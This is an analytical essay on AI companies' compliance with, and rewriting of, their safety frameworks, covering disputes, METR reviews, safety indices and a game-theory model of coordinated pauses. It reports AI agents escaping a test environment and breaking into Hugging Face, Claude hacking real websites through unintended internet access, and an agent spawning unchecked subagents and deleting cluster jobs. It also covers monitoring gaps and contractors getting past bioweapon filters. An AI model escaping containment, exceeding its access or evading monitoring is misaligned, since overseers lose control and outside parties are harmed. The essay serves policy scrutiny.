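A review might have been useful, because Semafor reported in 2023 that early testers had complained about the Bing chatbot, which became notorious for erratic behaviour after its public launch. But the board's rules were not public in 2022, so outsiders could not have known that Microsoft was breaking one.

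xAI's missed deadline was much easier to spot. It was one of the companies that promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. It published a draft that month, which covered only future models that were not yet in development, and promised a revised version within three months. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, pointed out when the deadline of 10 May had passed. xAI published the final version on 20 August and doesn't appear to have explained the delay.

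In October 2024, Anthropic published a list of its lapses under its first policy. Besides the late and weak tests, it had replaced the tasks it used to test a model's autonomy without amending the policy that specified them. In one area, it also hadn't designed its tests to establish the safety margin the policy called for, a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic considered the risk minimal in every case. It concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and that the company needed a better way to track its compliance.

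A much larger failure began seven months later. Starting with the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic's policy required filters to block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that the filters did not run for eleven months, until April 2026, on the platforms it uses to collect human feedback on its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges.

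A software flag meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so no alert reached a reviewer. Anthropic had said publicly that it let some users work without these filters, but that it manually checked that their organisations were legitimate and their security practices sound. In this case outside vendors did the vetting. Anthropic admits that many of these vendors could not have stopped even the less capable of the attackers it worries about, and that such an attacker could probably have got a job at one, for example as a red-teamer.

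Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people had typed on the platforms during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either a harmless or a harmful purpose.

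This is good evidence that nobody openly asked for help with a weapon. It is weaker evidence that no careful person spread innocent-looking questions over many conversations, because the search might not have connected them. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the failure raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it now considers other undiscovered failures of this kind more likely. Anthropic had not considered the feedback platforms in its February Risk Report, and it has raised that report's estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low".

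Nobody seems to have decided to break the rule. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) could have approved every model conscientiously without discovering that one channel had no filters. Preventing this kind of breach requires routine checks that each safeguard is running everywhere it should be, and Anthropic apparently had none for these platforms.

In April 2026, a tip from an outsider led Anthropic to discover a related failure. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and were using models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they could access Mythos Preview, which ran without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it, but unauthorized access had been possible for several weeks.

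### Disputes over what a rule requires

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes it as the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards", although the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The Midas Project objected that some of those safeguards were missing. Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI's framework requires protection at this level against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put this protection in place before deployment.

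OpenAI replied that the requirement applies only when strong hacking ability comes "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the system card. Its tests had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, and its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), agreed. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disagreed about the wording, saying it "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. OpenAI admits that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on proxies.

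The Midas Project is probably right about the framework's text. The framework requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity, and OpenAI clarified the condition about autonomy only in a document released with the model. OpenAI may still be right that GPT-5.3-Codex posed little danger of this kind.

OpenAI could also have complied without a new interpretation of the rule. The framework lets it meet this requirement by arguing that a model can't carry out harmful tasks on its own, and the autonomy tests might have supported that argument. OpenAI would then have had to show that the evidence was strong enough, which it avoided by saying that the rule didn't apply.

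Google's dispute is over whether its safety commitments cover a model released as experimental. In 2023 it promised the White House that it would publish safety reports for all significant new public releases. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a six-page model card on 16 April. Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that a model card would follow when the model became generally available. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping them and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous safety checks, including tests by outsiders.

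Google's framework set no deadline for publishing a model card, so the delay didn't violate it. The delay is harder to reconcile with Google's promise to the White House, because the public could use Gemini 2.5 Pro within days of its release but had no safety report to read for three weeks. Google may have kept the letter of that promise if "experimental" models don't count, but that reading would let a company offer a model to the public for weeks before reporting any test results.

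In September 2026 the Midas Project made another complaint, this time about the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI had published in May. The framework sets out risk tiers in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI committed to assigning each new model a tier from one to three in every category. But the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers. They used the Preparedness Framework instead, which has no assessment for loss of control, according to the Midas Project.

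OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with California's law. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit particular regulations. This response leaves unclear whether OpenAI assigned these models tiers. If it did so in unpublished documents, it could have kept at least part of the promise. If it never assigned them, it broke the rule. Either way, the public got no rating for loss of control in the months around the Hugging Face break-in, when it would have been most useful.

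The break-in itself led to a dispute over whether the research model involved had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) quoted Calvin and Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, who both thought it had. If so, OpenAI should have halted the model's development. OpenAI evidently disagreed, because it described Astra's September rating as its first at that level.

The critics' argument fits OpenAI's condition about novel attacks on hardened targets quite well, since nobody had told these agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI could reply that the targets weren't hardened, but that would be awkward because the targets included its own research infrastructure. Outsiders can't resolve the question without a definition of "hardened".

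The allegation against Anthropic over Claude Mythos Preview looks weaker. Anthropic's policy required it to publish a discussion of how a model changed its risk analysis whenever it publicly deployed a significantly more capable one. gentic.news reports an allegation that Anthropic did not do this for Mythos Preview in April 2026. But only about 50 organisations had access to the model, so it was arguably not publicly deployed. Anthropic also published a risk report on the model, in which it judged the overall risk to be very low but higher than for previous models.

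A company that isn't sure whether a rule applies can follow it anyway. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research that would have required a written case about misalignment. It admitted that ruling out the threshold required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised a few months earlier.

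### Risks that no rule covered

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 with no system card or other account of its safety tests, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a model card on 20 August, the same day as its final framework. The February draft hadn't covered models that were already in development, so xAI's delay in finishing its framework meant that Grok 4 had no framework to violate.

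Anthropic's August Risk Report lists several mistakes that don't seem to have broken any rule in its scaling policy. One concerns the reasoning Claude writes before it answers, which Anthropic tries to hide from the system that scores the model in reinforcement learning. Otherwise Claude could learn to write whatever reasoning scores well, and people who monitor it would learn less from reading it. Mowshowitz recounts that errors exposed the reasoning in an estimated 5.1% of Mythos Preview's training episodes and 2.7% of those for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic believes this substantially damaged its ability to monitor Mythos Preview. It had previously thought it had fixed almost all such leaks.

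In another case, an employee whose use of Claude was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent could start other agents, which ran without permission checks. Anthropic detected the problem because the agent deleted other jobs on the cluster, apparently by accident. Mowshowitz also points to 141,006 test runs in which Claude had unintended internet access. It hacked real websites in three incidents, and Anthropic noticed only during a review prompted by events at OpenAI.

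These failures weaken some of the evidence Anthropic uses to judge whether its models are safe. But under its current policy, Anthropic's plan for misalignment is to describe its models' behaviour, its monitoring and the level of risk. The plan sets no minimum amount of monitoring, so Anthropic was arguably following its policy when it reported gaps in its monitoring.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and that it missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped the test environment. According to the complaint, OpenAI maintains that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

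If California proves the charge, OpenAI will have broken its own rules, but perhaps not its published ones, because the Preparedness Framework sets no specific standard for isolating a model during a test.

### Scores for promises and for frameworks

Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored sixteen companies on whether their public disclosures showed that they were keeping their promises. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was 53%. On the promise to protect model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies got zero. The researchers could score only what companies had made public, so a zero doesn't mean that a company's weights were easy to steal.

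Stelling and colleagues assessed the content of twelve of the frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%. Even the strongest frameworks therefore had large gaps, although that conclusion depends on how well standards from older industries suit AI.

The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, the newest broad comparison, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Only four indicators concern safety frameworks, and grades for frameworks range from B- to F. The best grades were B+ for information sharing and D+ for existential safety.

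eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the overall scores on a scale where 4.0 is an A. Anthropic had 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports these as a C+ for Anthropic and a C for each of the others. On the institute's scale a C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02. The numbers are more informative than the letters, though a panel's opinions can't really be precise to two decimal places.

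Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in this edition of the Future of Life Institute's ranking, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, and Mistral came last.

Earlier editions covered fewer companies. The edition announced in December 2025 assessed eight (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). The 2024 edition graded six, giving Anthropic a C and the other five a D+ or lower, according to a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. Anthropic's rise from C to C+ since then is too small to show that the company has become safer.

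A high score for a framework means that experts liked the document, but they can't tell from it whether staff follow the rules or whether a safeguard is running. eWeek similarly cautions that none of the index's scores certify how safely a model performs in use. The 2026 edition ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. In July, the month after the index stopped taking evidence, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic ranked first overall, but its biological filters had been off for about 50,000 people for most of the year before that cut-off. The graders could have read Anthropic's statement that it vetted such users manually, but Anthropic didn't disclose the failure until August.

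### Why the most open companies have the longest lists of failures

The number of known departures is a poor guide to which companies best keep their commitments. Anthropic and OpenAI have the most known cases, but the public knows about most of Anthropic's because Anthropic reported them. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Mistral has no known cases because it has no published framework to break. Breaches of precise commitments are also easier to detect. Outsiders could see that xAI had missed its deadline, but they can't easily check whether Google brought a risk to an "acceptable level".

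Even the more open companies publish only some of their failures. Anthropic had an instance of Claude Mythos 5 compare a draft section of the August Risk Report with internal documents and messages. After 24 minutes, the model wrote that the section was candid and largely faithful, but criticized Anthropic for redacting an entire incident that was among the most informative about alignment. It added that the company could have published a less detailed version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. According to the complaint, OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about.

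These cases came to light in different ways. The Midas Project found the missing risk tiers by reading OpenAI's public documents, which anyone could have done. Outsiders usually learn of failures inside a company's own systems only if the company, an employee or a victim speaks up. Microsoft's test in India skipped the safety board, and the press did not report this for about a year and a half. Google's and Meta's public records would look much the same whether the companies had failures as serious as Anthropic's filter gap or none at all.

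Mowshowitz considered the August report a modestly positive sign about Anthropic, provided that the company wasn't hiding something worse. He had expected mistakes at least as bad, but hadn't expected Anthropic to disclose them all. His view seems fair, since penalizing a company for every admission would give it a reason to admit less. But the disclosure doesn't excuse Anthropic for taking eleven months to notice that the filters were off.

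## Why have companies rewritten their commitments?

When a company rewrites a rule before the rule applies, anyone relying on it loses its protection, even though the company hasn't broken it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each added commitments over the years and loosened others. This table lists the main cases in which Anthropic or OpenAI loosened a commitment.

| Date | Company | Earlier rule | Later rule |
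|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Might relax its safeguards in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe | Might relax them if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | A persuasion score above medium, with safeguards, barred release | No threshold for persuasion |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | No exception for rivals' releases | May lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections |
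| May 2025 | Anthropic | Level 3 security covered most insiders | It excluded insiders with access to the systems that process model weights |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Pause if it couldn't provide adequate safeguards | Explain the remaining risk; delay only in certain competitive situations |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Security against hostile states once AI dramatically sped up AI research | The same standard, as a recommendation to the industry |

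### How Anthropic's promise became a recommendation

In May 2025 Anthropic still described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), if a model needed level 3 security that the company couldn't provide, Anthropic would first look for an equally safe temporary measure, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. If it found none, it would delete the weights. It would also track the abilities of any model in pretraining and pause the run if that model became as capable as the one it couldn't secure.

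In Version 3.0, published in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and moved the strictest security standard into its recommendations for the industry. It also removed a threshold for models that could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher. For such a model, Anthropic would have had to show in writing that it had reduced the risks from misalignment to an acceptable level. GovAI notes that Anthropic no longer promises this, though the company's Risk Reports may include some of the same material.

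Anthropic rewrote its commitments in the same month that it struggled to show that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the entry-level researcher threshold, so the timing looks suspicious. But it still published its report on sabotage by the model, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had been arguing for the change for about a year.

The May 2025 change came even closer to when the rule would apply. Version 2.2 took effect eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to need level 3 protections. The previous version seems to have excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new one excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, defined as anyone who had lasting access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access.

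That definition depends on an employee's access rather than skill. Anthropic could therefore meet its standard even if an ordinary engineer who worked on those systems could steal a model. These employees are the hardest to guard against, and Karnofsky says that people at Anthropic had disagreed about whether level 3 was supposed to cover them. The company may have been correcting a standard it could not realistically meet, but it made the change in a footnote, about a week before it needed to meet the standard.

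Version 2.2 also listed the ability to carry out cyberattacks as one that might require stronger safeguards. Anthropic promised to test for it and to consider giving different users different levels of access. Version 3.0 no longer covered cyberattacks or nuclear and radiological weapons. According to GovAI, Anthropic gave no reason, but it may have decided that these risks were unlikely to be catastrophic. About six weeks later, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, much as the deleted passage had suggested, although its policy no longer addressed when to do so.

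### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind changed

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has had no threshold for persuasion, even for a model far more persuasive than GPT-4o, which OpenAI had rated a medium risk. OpenAI decided to address persuasion through other policies, such as limits on using its products for political campaigning. This may be reasonable, because persuasion is hard to measure and rarely causes mass deaths directly, but rules for customers don't oblige OpenAI to hold back a model.

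The same rewrite added the clause about rivals. Its conditions are stricter than those of Anthropic's 2024 exception, because OpenAI must remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic had promised instead to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the danger. Neither company is known to have used its exception.

Google DeepMind's changes are more mixed. In February 2025, it dropped its framework's threshold for models that could acquire resources and sustain copies of themselves, and added a section on deceptive models. It also presented its security levels as recommendations for the whole industry, and warned that Google's own adoption of them might depend on what others did. Anthropic reached much the same position a year later, after making promises that had sounded much firmer. Since the February 2025 update, Google has mostly added to its framework. It introduced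 a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework, and lower thresholds for less severe harm in April 2026.

### The case for rewriting

When Anthropic wrote its first policy, it hoped that if a model crossed a threshold, it could use the evidence to persuade governments and other companies to introduce safeguards too. By 2026, as Anthropic explained when it announced the rewrite, the evidence had turned out to be much less clear than it had hoped. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

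Governments had turned their attention to competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also doubted that one company could provide the strictest safeguards alone. RAND considers the fifth level on its security scale, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, "currently not possible". Anthropic could have technically kept its promises by defining its higher safety levels loosely enough to meet easily, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

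Anthropic mainly argues that if one developer pauses to build safeguards and others don't, the least careful companies will set the pace of development, and the one that paused may lose its ability to do useful safety research. It said in July that this hadn't happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023, says that getting one company to pause alone was never a main goal, though he accepts that Anthropic gave people the impression that it was. In his account, the old policy had begun to distort the company's judgement. Anthropic's leaders thought its models could well cross the next thresholds within two years, and the company would probably have had to pause, perhaps for years, to meet the required standards. This put staff under great pressure to conclude that each model was below the threshold. Karnofsky doesn't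 think they made unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure himself. Such pressure is a serious problem because a company that expects a test result to force a long pause has a reason to test less thoroughly.

He also doubts that a pause by Anthropic alone would work as a warning. He expects that if the company paused while the evidence was ambiguous, officials would think it was overreacting, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire people. He can imagine circumstances in which pausing alone would be right, but doesn't think anyone can reliably define them in advance.

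### Does a rule that bends to competition still work?

Companies usually want to skip safeguards because a rival is about to release something, so a rule that gives way under competition fails when people need it most. Sam Altman seems to agree, at least in principle. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his view that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do, although OpenAI's own framework allows it to do so.

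Anthropic has changed its default, although its defenders can argue that its promise was always weaker than it sounded, because it had contained an exception from the start, and a fairly broad one since 2024. The company used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals were careless. It now starts from weaker safeguards and adopts the strict ones if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. Its policy therefore no longer favours caution when nobody is sure what rivals are doing.

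Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation) but giving only their own views, at first reacted rather negatively to Anthropic's rewritten commitments. They think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Previously, doing so would have broken a promise to pause, which would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulators. They don't think a Risk Report that admits to high risk and justifies the release anyway will have the same effect. They also think an actual pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic considered the danger serious.

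Williams and Freund became more positive about Anthropic's rewrite after studying it more closely. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they would rather a company be honest about its limits than leave in place a promise it won't follow. Anthropic also kept its existing protections, and its new Risk Reports cover internal models. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without copying the reports. They leave open whether the rewrite will do more good than harm, since that depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how others respond.

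They also suggest that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain level of ability. The argument about competitors doesn't apply to board approval, because a board can meet in a day and no rival would overtake Anthropic in that time. Anthropic still hasn't given its board a general vote on such deployments.

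Williams and Freund thought Anthropic's own logic implied that it should push harder for regulation, and it has since done so. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June Dario Amodei called for mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

### A worked example

Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to pause. The invented numbers below represent how good each outcome is for each company, counting both its profits and its safety. A's number comes first.

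| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both continue and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused. This situation is called a prisoner's dilemma.

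A can make pausing B's best choice by promising to pause only if it can verify that B has paused. B then gets 3 by pausing, because A pauses too, and 1 by continuing, because A also continues. An unconditional promise doesn't help, because if B believes that A will pause whatever happens, B can continue and get 4.

This works only if A can tell what B is doing. Say that B claims to have paused but secretly continues, and A has a probability q of noticing. B gets 1 if A notices and 4 if it doesn't, so on average cheating is worth

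q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − 3q.

Pausing honestly is worth 3, so B prefers it only if q is greater than 1/3. A may also make the opposite mistake and conclude, with probability f, that an honest B is cheating. A then continues, leaving B as the lone pauser with a payoff of 0. Honest pausing is now worth only 3(1 − f), and B prefers it only if

q − f > 1/3.

If A raised a false alarm 20% of the time, it would have to catch more than 53% of cheating.

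B also has to trust A. Once B has paused, A could get 4 by breaking its promise, and a policy that A can amend alone gives B little reassurance. Each time a company rewrites a commitment, its next one becomes harder to believe. GovAI reports that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments because of the February rewrite.

Karnofsky doubts that real AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks some developers not far behind the leaders would see any pause as a chance to overtake them. If B is confident of winning the race, it might assign a value of 3.5, instead of 1, to the outcome in which both continue. A's conditional promise would then fail even with perfect verification, because the most A can offer B is 3.

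The example also leaves out short or partial pauses, which makes the competitive argument look stronger than it is. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, and Anthropic postponed a pretraining run by six weeks that November. Neither waited for its rivals to agree. Competition is a much better reason to avoid promising a pause of several years than a pause of several weeks.

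### Anthropic's promises about competitors

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) promises delays in two competitive situations. One is when Anthropic has a clear lead in highly capable models, which avoids the dilemma because no rival is close enough to benefit from the delay. But this promise requires "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It may therefore never apply in a close race.

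Anthropic also promises to delay if all its competitors at that level can make strong safety arguments and it can't yet match them. This is closer to A's conditional promise, but one careless company is enough to release Anthropic from it. Anthropic would also have to know how its competitors protect unreleased models, and it admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether the promise applies. A rival therefore can't count on Anthropic to respond to its restraint, which removes much of the incentive the promise was supposed to create. Karnofsky expects these commitments to do little good or harm as written, and sees them mainly as a signal of Anthropic's intentions.

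A more modest promise by Anthropic may have more effect. The company will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard works better than its own and the cost is comparable. Anthropic has to verify only one safeguard at one company, and the competitor has a good reason to publicise it. A company could use this promise to spread better filters or monitoring, but not to bring about a long pause.

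OpenAI's clause about rivals works in the opposite direction because it lets OpenAI lower its safeguards after a rival's careless release but doesn't commit it to raise them after a careful one. Verification is easier here, since anyone can see that a rival has released a model and outsiders can test it. A rival that cares about safety might hesitate to release a dangerous model if it knew OpenAI could respond by lowering its own standards, but the clause wouldn't deter one that doesn't care.

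### Shared limits

By the autumn of 2026, leaders at both companies were calling for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Karpf questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race. The leading company has an interest in everyone slowing down, because it stays ahead. Karnofsky, however, thinks the leading company is the most credible one to propose a draw, since it would be giving up a likely win.

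OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a slowdown earlier that month. The same day, OpenAI reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). Pachocki thought the best argument for speed was the need to build defences against other AI systems, but he warned against letting this "become an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

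On 22 November, Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) detailed the shared limits that OpenAI wants. Developers would promise not to pass the first limit until they had reached a concrete safety milestone, such as finding a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their reasoning. Stanciuc adds that companies would agree on common tests and ways to check each other's safety claims. In effect, every company would make A's promise at the same time.

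The limits would depend partly on a model's log-perplexity. This is the average of −ln p over a text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so a lower score is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score ln 2, or about 0.69. OpenAI's models have gone from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for the newest, according to Stanciuc. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be.

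These scores aren't directly comparable between companies. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two equally good models have a total loss of 1,040 on the same text (the sum of −ln p over all its tokens). If one company divides the text into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,950, their scores are 0.80 and 0.53. The second model appears to have passed a limit of 0.70 that the first hasn't reached. Companies could solve this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters, which is the same for both.

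Verification is a harder problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing than computing power alone, because companies are getting more out of the same chips. But outsiders can see a data centre being built, while only the developer can measure the perplexity of a model it keeps secret, so a company could leave its best model out of its report. RL can also make a model more dangerous without changing the base model's score, so the other measurements in Pachocki's proposal would have to cover that.

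No company has had to limit its work yet, because no first limit has been set. But OpenAI did give up some secrecy by publishing its scores, which let competitors see its progress more clearly. Publishing scores is a sensible first step because it makes secret progress slightly easier to notice, which raises q in the example, and it requires a company to give up far less than a pause would. Amodei has proposed a more direct form of verification, in which outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's.

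Leaders at both companies also want governments to set rules. OpenAI writes that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments". Amodei still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but his November essay outlines legislation that would set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A law can change the payoffs. If a government imposed a penalty of 2 on any company that continued, continuing alone would be worth 2 instead of 4, and continuing together would be worth −1 instead of 1. Each company would then do better by pausing, whatever the other did.

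The government would still have to detect the companies that continued, and an American law wouldn't bind a developer in China. Amodei therefore wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. OpenAI has called for an international body that could slow AI development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

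## What do outside reviewers find, and what are they allowed to see?

Dario Amodei's proposal for verifying a slowdown relies on outside evaluators who can see what a company's own employees see. Anthropic started giving a METR team this kind of access in 2026, and METR's reviews of its Risk Reports are the best evidence so far of what such evaluators can find.

Outside scrutiny of AI companies includes three different jobs, though people often call all of it auditing. Testers try to find out what a model can do and how it behaves. Reviewers judge whether the evidence supports the company's argument that its risks are acceptable. Auditors check whether the company followed its own procedures. A company could pass an audit because it followed every step, yet still have reached the wrong conclusion about its risks. Reviewers could also endorse a correct conclusion without learning that someone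 had switched off a safeguard.

METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten working days when it evaluated the model before its release. But it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee.

### A survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Its main reason was that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The model scored too high on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to prove this, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

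METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) found this evidence inadequate. The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most reassuring answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 45% would have picked the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%, so even a unanimous result couldn't have shown that the risk was very low.

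The wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic told staff at the start that the survey was one of its main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached the next safety level, and it labelled the key table as covering abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR was already sceptical that people can judge how much AI affects their work, because of its own experiments with programmers.

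Five of the 16 participants didn't choose the reassuring answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five. By Anthropic's account, they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The company then reported that none of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the company had counted a missing answer as a no. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the employees hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

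METR also found gaps in Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic assumed without argument that AI would automate AI research before it automated other dangerous research. It also overlooked that AI could greatly speed up progress without replacing every researcher, for example by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because Opus 4.6 had been on sale for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. Most of that evidence didn't exist when Anthropic released the model, so Anthropic seems to have been right about the risk without having shown it.

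### What Anthropic changed

On 27 April METR sent Anthropic two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood and one that anticipated small corrections. METR expected Anthropic to make clear that one employee had never directly answered, and to describe the improvements to the model's tools as "modest", as the survey had. The weaknesses in the survey and the argument remained, and METR (2026) recommended that people read the original version.

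Anthropic's next Risk Report, in August, came closer to what METR wanted because it estimated how much AI was accelerating the company's research. METR's criticism may have contributed, but Anthropic had also been rewriting its threshold for automated research in the meantime.

An earlier review had a clearer effect. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by sabotaging its work. METR agreed with the overall level of risk but doubted some of the evidence and reasoning. Anthropic said the exercise, which also included a review by its own staff, led it to substantially revise its account of how such harm could happen.

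### Less than two, or about two?

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A doubling in the pace of progress is central to Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

METR could read a private version, which was less certain. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used numbers from the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator. It thought Anthropic would have informed people better by describing the result as roughly two rather than less than two.

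METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it was plausible that those models "had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Anthropic had privately conceded almost the same thing, so they disagreed more about what the public should have been told than about the facts.

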